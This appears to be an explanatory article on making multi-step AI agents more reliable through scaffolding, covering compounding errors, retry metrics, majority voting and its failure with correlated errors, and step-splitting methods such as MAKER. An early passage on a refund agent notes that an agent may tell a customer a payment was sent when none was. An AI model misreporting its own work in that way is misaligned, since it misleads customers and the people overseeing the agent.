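# Making AI Agents Reliable with External Checks, Retries and Guardrails

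## Why capable agents fail, and what a scaffold can add

An AI agent is a software system that works on a task over many steps, with a language model choosing what to do at each one. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text, including requests to use tools such as a database search or a payment function. The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools, keeps the records and holds the permissions. Testing an agent tests both parts at once, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so a poor result may come from either.

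A developer can make an agent more dependable by training a better model or by improving the scaffold around it. Businesses that rent a model from an AI company can usually change only the scaffold, but this can make a large difference. The group behind Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which measures whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The model did far better in a scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in the group's earlier scaffold, and the group declared the benchmark solved. Part of the gain came from correcting grading errors by hand.

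Suppose an online shop uses an agent that takes 20 steps to process a refund. The agent finds the order, confirms who the customer is, reads the returns policy, compares dates, works out the amount, sends the payment and closes the ticket. Anthropic sketches a test for this kind of agent that checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and the log for an identity check and a payment within a set limit. The agent's closing message is weak evidence of success, because the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way when no payment has gone out.

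### How small errors compound

Let e be the step error rate, the probability that one step goes wrong given that everything before it was right. If e is the same at every step, and nothing repairs an error once it has happened, then the probability of getting through n steps is

(1 − e)^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 20-step refund 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

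| Step error rate | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% | about 138 steps |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

The last column comes from rearranging the formula to solve for task length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the length at which an agent still succeeds with probability s as ln(s) / ln(1 − e). For small e and s = 50%, that is roughly 0.69 / e, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long. The paper concludes, optimistically, that a gain in step accuracy that looks trivial on a short test can make a large difference on a long one. But the same formula sets a demanding standard for the shop's agent, which can make only about one error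 in 2,000 steps if it is to complete 99% of its refunds.

Both of the formula's assumptions can fail. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, which is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect start.

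To find out why, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories of earlier turns and controlled how many mistakes each contained. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the beginning, so length alone explains part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added mistakes to the history. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make errors when it sees its own earlier ones. Larger models also showed the effect, but models that reason at length before answering did not. One of these, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Current agents built on reasoning models should therefore be less affected, though their errors still compound.

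The assumption that nothing repairs an error, by contrast, makes the formula underestimate success. Real agents sometimes notice that a search has returned the wrong order and search again, and some wrong steps don't affect the result. The formula is therefore a baseline, but it also shows how a scaffold can help. If a check catches and repairs nine in ten wrong steps, the effective error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the same model's success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

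### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two metrics with similar names measure success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer-service agents, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, averaged across tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@3 is 99.2% and pass^3 is 51.2%. Pass@10 is practically 100%, while pass^10 is about 11%.

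Researchers estimate pass^3 (the chance that three runs all succeed) and pass@3 (the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds) from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 40%. All ten contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

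Which number matters depends on whether there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can generate ten versions of a function and keep one that passes, so pass@10 is a fair measure. A customer gets one refund decision, and the shop needs it to be right for every customer, which is closer to pass^k. The gap between the two numbers also indicates how much a scaffold could improve results. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks with one attempt and 99% with three, a good enough check could pick out the right answer from the three attempts.

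An agent's average score doesn't show how much retries could help. An agent that scores 80% might have an 80% chance of solving each task, in which case more attempts would solve nearly all of them. Or it might always solve the same 80% of tasks and never the rest, in which case more attempts would add nothing. Real agents fall in between. *E-Bench* (2026) tests multi-step tool use in product settings and gives no credit for partly correct results. The best model it tested, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8% over three attempts. If each attempt had that chance of success on every task, the model would solve about 98% of tasks at least once (pass@3) and about 40% all three times (pass^3). The actual figures were 87.6% and 58.8%. The model failed all three attempts on about one task in eight, whereas chance alone would predict one in 55.

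*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, provides a starker example. On the 48 tasks in its "go" tier, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% and every time on 31%. It never succeeded on any of the 18 tasks in the "divert" tier. The newer GPT-6 Astra had identical pass@3 and pass^3 on the "stop" tier, which means it solved each task on every attempt or on none. Repetition helps with random errors, which vary between attempts, but not with systematic errors, which recur.

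### The Princeton study of reliability

A success rate also doesn't show how an agent fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency means that the agent treats the same refund request the same way each time. Robustness means that it copes when a customer words the request differently or the database times out. Predictability means that its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, means that the harm stays limited when the agent fails.

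The researchers released the study in February 2026 and presented an expanded version at the machine learning conference ICML later that year. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 tasks from *τ-bench*, in which the agent deals with simulated airline customers, after dropping 24 that contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. A separate model read the records and flagged broken rules.

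Their measure of outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 when all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 when half succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months and reliability rose much less. On *τ-bench* the reliability gains were moderate; on GAIA, with its open-ended questions, there was hardly any improvement. Progress differed by dimension too:

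- Most models already coped well with broken tools, but several still stumbled over a reworded instruction.
- Newer models judged their overall success rate better. On GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling which particular tasks they would fail.
- Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- Rule violations became rarer. The commonest kind was a wrong charge or refund.

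Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, shows that accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80% across the 15 models, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Its newest models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it does not yet cover the GPT-6 generation. Princeton University's *Agent: GPT-5.5* lists the model's consistency as 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on GAIA. Even on the airline tasks, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model broke at least one rule in about 6% of cases.

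The headline finding needs some care because it partly results from how consistency is scored. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. In Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA*, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as agents with accuracies of 69%, 73% and 79%. A weak model can therefore start with a high score that leaves later models little room to improve. This doesn't affect the more direct evidence that agents able to solve a task often fail it on another run.

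Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan raise doubts about their own work in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the February version. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but a straight line through their data would still reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't believe progress will follow that line, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they would keep worrying about how agents fail until accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. Even 99.9% accuracy on 20-step tasks allows only one error in about 20,000 steps.

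Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and they note that other scaffolds could give quite different results. Their figures describe how dependable models are in a fairly plain scaffold, but don't measure how much adding checks would improve the same models' results. In *The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL)*, an analysis of 2,184 agent runs, Kirgis (2025) found that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they were able to verify a candidate solution. This hints that checks help, but it is a correlation, and tasks whose answers are easy to verify may also be easier to solve.

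### What a check gets wrong

A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output or an action. It can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets through something wrong or harmful, such as a refund to the wrong person. A false rejection blocks something right or harmless, such as a refund to a customer with a valid claim.

Writers use the more familiar term "false positive" in opposite senses, depending on whether "positive" means flagging an error or passing a test. In the instructions Rabanser and colleagues give their judging model, a false positive is a harmless act that the judge flags as an error, which is a false rejection. In work on retries, it usually means a wrong answer that passes the test, which is a false acceptance.

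In a hypothetical example, an agent handles 1,000 refunds, each taking 20 steps with a 1% error rate per step. About 818 refunds are right and 182 are wrong. A final check that accepts 10% of the wrong refunds and rejects 5% of the right ones would let 18 wrong refunds through and stop 164. It would also stop 41 correct ones, which would make up a fifth of all rejections.

To compare methods, it helps to have a common measure of how much of the problem each one solves. The share of failures removed is

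1 − (failure rate with the scaffold) / (failure rate without it)

If a clerk takes over the 205 rejected cases and settles them all correctly, 18 of the original 182 failures remain, a 90% reduction. If the shop drops the rejected cases instead, 223 customers end up without the right outcome, more than the 182 before, so the share of failures removed is negative. The shop has still avoided 164 wrong payments, which may matter more to it than the extra refusals. So the share of failures removed means little unless readers know what counts as a failure and what happens to rejected cases.

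The share of failures removed makes gains comparable at different success rates. Going from 80% to 90% success removes half the failures, and so does going from 98% to 99%, although the second gain is only one percentage point. The share can also differ between a step and a whole task. Repairing nine in ten wrong steps removes 90% of step errors, but 89% of task failures over 20 steps and 85% over 100, because a longer task gives the remaining errors more chances to occur.

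Developers have six main methods for raising that share without touching the model, and often combine them:

- **Voting:** run the model several times on the same question and take the most common answer.
- **Splitting:** cut a long task into small steps and settle each, for instance by a vote, before starting the next.
- **Retrying:** when a check rejects the work, try again until something passes or the budget runs out.
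- **Tool checks:** let a program, such as a test suite or a database query, accept or reject the work.
- **Model checks:** have a model review the work, either the one that produced it or another.
- **Limits on action:** block certain actions, or hold them for approval, whatever the model proposes.

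## Voting over repeated attempts

In voting, the scaffold asks the model the same question several times, with randomness switched on so that the answers can differ. It groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "40" and "40.00" count as one refund amount, and returns the answer with the largest group. This requires no test suite or reviewer. The attempts don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. When they all come from one model, researchers call the method self-consistency.

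The online shop could ask its agent five times how much to refund a customer, then pay the most common amount. It has to hold the vote before issuing any refund, because if each attempt issued its own, the customer would be paid five times.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the rule as

ŷ = arg max_y Σ 1[yᵢ = y]

The sum counts how many attempts gave each candidate answer y, and the rule keeps the answer with the highest count. The guide also cites the kind of result that made voting popular. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Google's older model PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one attempt and 74.4% with a vote over 40 attempts, so voting removed 41% of the failures.

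### Condorcet's theorem

The argument for voting dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered voters facing a question with two possible answers. Suppose each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. Then a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. For an odd number of votes n, the majority is right with probability

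Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of n. With five votes at 70%, exactly three are right 30.9% of the time, exactly four 36.0% and all five 16.8%. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, which removes 46% of the failures.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
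|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

The bottom row shows how the same arithmetic can make voting reduce accuracy. If a model is more likely to be wrong than right on a two-way question, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other. If a model is right 30% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than, say, 5% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick the right answer. But if one wrong answer comes up 35% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick that one instead.

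A model's average accuracy doesn't determine whether voting will help. For example, on a test of two yes-or-no questions, a model with a 90% chance of getting the first right and a 40% chance of getting the second right averages 65%. Using the majority answer from 11 attempts at each question raises the first to almost 100% but lowers the second to 25%, so the average drops to 62%.

### Votes that lower the score

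Something like this may have happened in *DIANOIA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared single attempts with a vote over five attempts on four benchmarks. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, with its reasoning mode off.

| Test | One attempt | Vote of five | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83.6% | 86.4% | 17% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 76.0% | 78.0% | 8% |
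| BFCL-SP (calls to software tools) | 81.8% | 82.3% | 3% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 70.0% | 56.7% | −44% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the fall on AIME to problems that the model solves less than half the time. That can't be the whole explanation, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a wrong answer can win only if several attempts arrive at it. The result is also uncertain, because the test has just 30 problems and the number solved fell from 21 to 17. The 95% confidence intervals run from 53% to 87% for single attempts and from 40% to 73% for the vote. A loss like this is consistent with the theory, but its size could easily be different on another set of problems.

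Other work suggests that the danger is real on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote over 64 attempts with a single attempt on each problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports results for two models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other. The overall score does not necessarily fall, because large gains on the remaining problems can offset these losses. Agreement among the first few attempts was a poor guide to which problems to vote on.

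Narrow wins seem to be a warning sign. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) looked at small models that answered each maths problem five times. The five attempts produced three to four different answers on average. In 80–90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two votes. In 42–67% of the harmful cases, the right answer was among the five but lost the vote.

The shop could act on a yes-or-no refund decision only when at least four of the five attempts agree, and pass the other cases to a clerk. If each attempt is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the shop would act on 56% of cases and be wrong in 5.5% of those. If it always followed the majority, it would be wrong in 16% of all cases. Used this way, a vote is a check that rejects uncertain work, and its value depends on how often a large majority is wrong.

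In code and tool use, votes for correct answers often split because there are many ways to write a correct program, and two correct answers seldom match word for word. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gains on MBPP and BFCL-SP to this. One solution is to run the programs on the same input and vote on the outputs.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have used voting for decades. In N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces to 1978, several teams each write their own program from the same specification. All the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. The promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

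*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities separately write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million more and compared its output with that of a reference program.

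Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such tests, by Shape of Code's calculation. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied from one another, and programs from both universities contained the shared faults. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong in the same way. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also counts.

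The study covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may deliver less reliability than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs from different agent systems and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs shared the most common fault, which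 was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, a 66% reduction. That average overstates the benefit of voting, because one very poor program produced more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. Voting doesn't help when two of the three programs contain the same fault, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

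### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians have a simple way to express how much correlated errors weaken a vote. Score each voter 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, and let v be the variance of that score. The average score of k independent voters has variance v / k. If the errors of any two voters have an average correlation of r, the variance rises to (v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r). A smaller panel of fully independent voters would have the same variance if its size were

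k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the effective number of votes. It equals k when r is 0. When r is 1, all the voters err on the same items, so together they count as one vote. The effective number can't exceed 1 / r, however many voters are added.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human readers chose. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth about 2.6 votes.

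The panel got 72.0% of the items right, and its best single member got 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two further sets of sentences, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. The shop's plan to act only on large majorities is much less safe if its errors are correlated in this way.

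Ambiguity in the sentence pairs doesn't explain much of this result. Some of the shared "errors" could be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80% of the human readers agreed. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges, which raised the panel's score by at most 0.2 percentage points, even with help from the correct answers. A statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone recovered about a tenth of the lost accuracy on one set of sentences and lowered the score on another.

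Several of Kohli's models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) includes newer ones. Its main panel has ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. The judges decide which of two responses to a request is better.

| Panel | Votes cast | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
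| Kohli: nine models from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: the same six with five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Mixing models from different developers does surprisingly little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hossain and colleagues predicted that judges from the same model family would share more errors. This was false on their main dataset but true on a second, where the ten judges were still worth only 3.4 independent votes. The three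 leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

Combining strong and weak models lowered the correlation much more, as the last row of the table shows. But a larger number of effective votes doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. On the main dataset, the three leading models reached 93.3% by majority vote and the mixed panel of 11 reached 91.5%, because the weaker models' extra errors outweighed the benefit of their independence. On a dataset about safety, where the leading models had a smaller advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

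A single average can also hide a small group of judges that make mistakes on the same items. In Hossain and colleagues' main panel, the majority was wrong on 319 items, and removing one cluster of similar judges would have corrected 104 of them.

### Asking the same model again

If models from rival companies share so many errors, repeated attempts by one model should share even more. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 yes-or-no verdicts from 28 models on facts, maths solutions, code and common misconceptions. They describe each voter as having a hidden score that is partly shared with the other voters and partly its own. The correlation between these scores, ρ, is a different measure from r and is usually higher.

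With more votes, the voters' individual parts cancel out but the shared part remains. If each voter is right with probability p, above one half, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For voters who are right 80% of the time and have a ρ of 0.6, close to the average that Li and Hai measured between open models from different families, the error rate never falls below about 14%. Unlimited voting would remove only about 31% of the failures. For repeated attempts by a single model, the median ρ was 1.00, and a vote over three gained almost nothing.

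Voting does better when the answer comes at the end of a long calculation, probably because the attempts then have more chances to diverge at random. Althoubi ran eight attempts per problem on five sets of questions. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, voting removed about 25% of the failures. On the other four sets, it removed 16% for models that reasoned at length before answering and 9% for models that didn't.

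Current agents mostly rely on reasoning models, and reasoning affects voting in two opposing ways. Althoubi tested two sizes of the model Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. That makes a wrong majority more likely on problems the model finds hard. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Giving more weight to attempts in which the model seemed more confident didn't help, and none of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset reliably beat a plain vote count.

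Attempts can also share an error because they share evidence. If the shop's database contains an outdated returns policy, five attempts that read it will agree on the same wrong refund. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the effect for nine voters who are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2% of cases. If bad evidence raises each voter's error rate to 80% in one case in ten, the majority is wrong in 11.6% of cases, and one in ten unanimous verdicts is wrong.

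### When voting is worth using

Voting suits questions with a short answer that software can compare, such as an amount, a category or a yes-or-no decision. It can also work for code if the scaffold compares what the programs do. Whole agent runs are harder to compare because two successful runs may take different routes, so voting on single steps is often more practical in a long task.

Voting also helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one on enough questions to outweigh the losses on the others. A developer can check this by running the model several times on a few hundred past cases with known outcomes. The test should count the errors that voting fixes separately from the right answers it spoils. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these two outcomes, which it calls rescues and regressions, for methods that overrule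 a majority. The same count works equally well for the vote itself. If the shop finds that voting fixes 30 refunds and spoils 25, the small net gain may not justify paying for five attempts each time.

A few votes usually capture most of the benefit. In Kohli's panel, the first five judges provided 90% as many effective votes as all nine. Beyond that point, it is probably better to make the attempts less alike than to add more of them, for example by having one work from the written policy and another from the customer's order history. If the shop has a good independent check, extra attempts are more useful with the check than with a vote, because the check can accept a right answer that only one attempt found.

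A shop that relies on voting should have a clerk review close votes first, but also a sample of the refunds decided unanimously. In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's calculation, checking close votes works better than checking cases at random when bad evidence misleads each voter 80% of the time. Random checks work better when it misleads them 90% of the time, because more of the errors are then in unanimous verdicts.

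## Splitting long tasks into small checked steps

A vote on the final refund amount comes late in the process. If the agent opens the wrong order at step 2, it then reads the wrong purchase date, applies the policy to the wrong item and calculates the wrong amount, though each of these later steps may be correct given its input. With a check right after step 2, the agent would have needed to repeat only one search.

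Early errors can also cause new ones. Sinha and colleagues showed that some models make more mistakes after seeing their own, and also looked for this pattern in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that it appeared in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They warn that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

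*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Errors may be easier to repair on easy tasks, so the repairs may not explain the whole difference. Still, one uncorrected error often seems to be enough to make a task fail.

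### One move per call

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible steps. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Models that attempt the whole puzzle at once usually succeed with up to five or six disks but almost always fail with more.

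Their scaffold, MAKER, has three parts:

- **One step per call.** Each call to the model makes a single move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next call.
- **Voting with a required lead.** The scaffold keeps asking for the same move until one answer has k more votes than any other.
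- **Discarding suspicious replies.** The scaffold throws away any reply that is too long or in the wrong format and asks again.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, which is above one half, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The vote is then a race between two candidates, and the right one wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For a task of s steps, the probability that every vote goes the right way is

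(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

At p = 0.99, a vote is 99 times as likely to be right as wrong, so each extra vote in the required lead reduces the chance of a wrong result by a factor of about 99.

| Required lead (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Success over a million steps | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% | 2.0 |
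| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

By the same arithmetic, longer tasks need few extra votes per step. Raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about 99 times as long at the same success rate, so the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of success, a million steps need a lead of four votes, and a billion need a lead of six.

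Requiring a lead also takes fewer calls on average than a vote of fixed size. A scaffold that always took a simple majority would need nine calls per step to match the 99% in the table. MAKER stops after four calls if the answers all agree, and makes more only when they differ.

The method depends on short steps. If each call made 500 moves and the scaffold compared whole sequences, an attempt would get all 500 right only 0.7% of the time, and two attempts would rarely match. A million-step task would then be more than 100 times as expensive, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

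### The million-step run

Before the full run, the researchers measured how often various models got a single move wrong and used the formula to project how much a run with a 95% chance of success would cost.

| Model | Step error rate | Required lead | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
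| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |

These models now look dated. The most accurate, o3-mini, was not the cheapest overall because each call cost more. The open model gpt-oss-20B made 16 times as many errors as GPT-4.1 mini but would still have cost half as much. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the open model's host.

MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The formula gives a 98.9% chance of this at the measured error rate. A single success can't confirm that figure, but the number of undecided steps also fell exponentially after the third round of voting, as the theory predicts.

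A few steps were much harder than the rest, for no obvious reason. The hardest, step 10,241, took 18 votes. In two of the wrong replies, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk, and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. It then wrote down the resulting position differently in each reply, which split the wrong votes between two answers. If the two answers had matched, the right answer would have needed more votes to pull ahead, or might have lost.

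Such correlated errors were more common than the early tests suggested. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong twice. If errors had been independent, the first two votes in the full run would both have been wrong on only one or two steps. The researchers found many more such steps when they counted overlong replies and repaired malformed ones. Discarding those replies removed much of the excess. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, so the final scaffold cut replies off at 750 tokens.

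### What the puzzle made easy

The model in MAKER did not have to plan. Its prompt contained a two-part rule: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move with another disk. The researchers had also chosen how to divide the task, and every step had exactly one right answer that software could compare. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the whole puzzle.

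Meyerson and colleagues accept the point about code but reply that they wanted to test how well a scaffold performs as the number of steps grows, not to solve the puzzle. The puzzle suits that purpose because the right answer to every step is known. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of error correction, but it gives little reason to think that refunds or software projects would divide as neatly. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), by Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, describes the system as carrying out a known plan and names planning as the next step.

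The researchers made a small start on that by having GPT-4.1 mini break multiplication problems into simpler ones by itself. Votes decided both how to split each problem and which answers to accept. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication also has exact answers, so this doesn't show how the method would handle a plan that people could reasonably disagree about.

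A more basic problem is that the formula assumes the model's most likely answer is the right one at every step. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer at a step, requiring a larger lead makes that answer more likely to win, as in any majority vote. One such step among a million is enough to make the task fail, however reliable the others are.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 when n is 13. They supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call and required a lead of three votes, but did not discard suspicious replies as MAKER does. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run at n = 14 and in 96% at n = 16, but in none at n = 15, where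 it got a few particular steps wrong more than half the time. Length can't explain the failure at n = 15, because GPT-5.2 almost always solved the longer puzzle at n = 16.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to look ahead when the first votes on a move disagree. The scaffold asks the model for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It rejects any sequence that conflicts with moves already made, then takes a vote on the current move. Working ahead can reveal a contradiction that isn't visible in a single move. This method raised o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 from zero to 76%, and GPT-5.2's at n = 15 from zero to 100%. The method can't help when the first votes are unanimous and wrong, because the scaffold then accepts the move without looking ahead.

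### How small the steps should be

Dividing a task can also lose information. In the Towers of Hanoi, the next call needs only the previous move and the position of the disks. In a refund task, the first call might pass on the order number but leave out the customer's remark that the parcel arrived broken. Later calls would then apply the wrong rule, and a vote among them probably wouldn't catch the error because they would all be missing the same fact.

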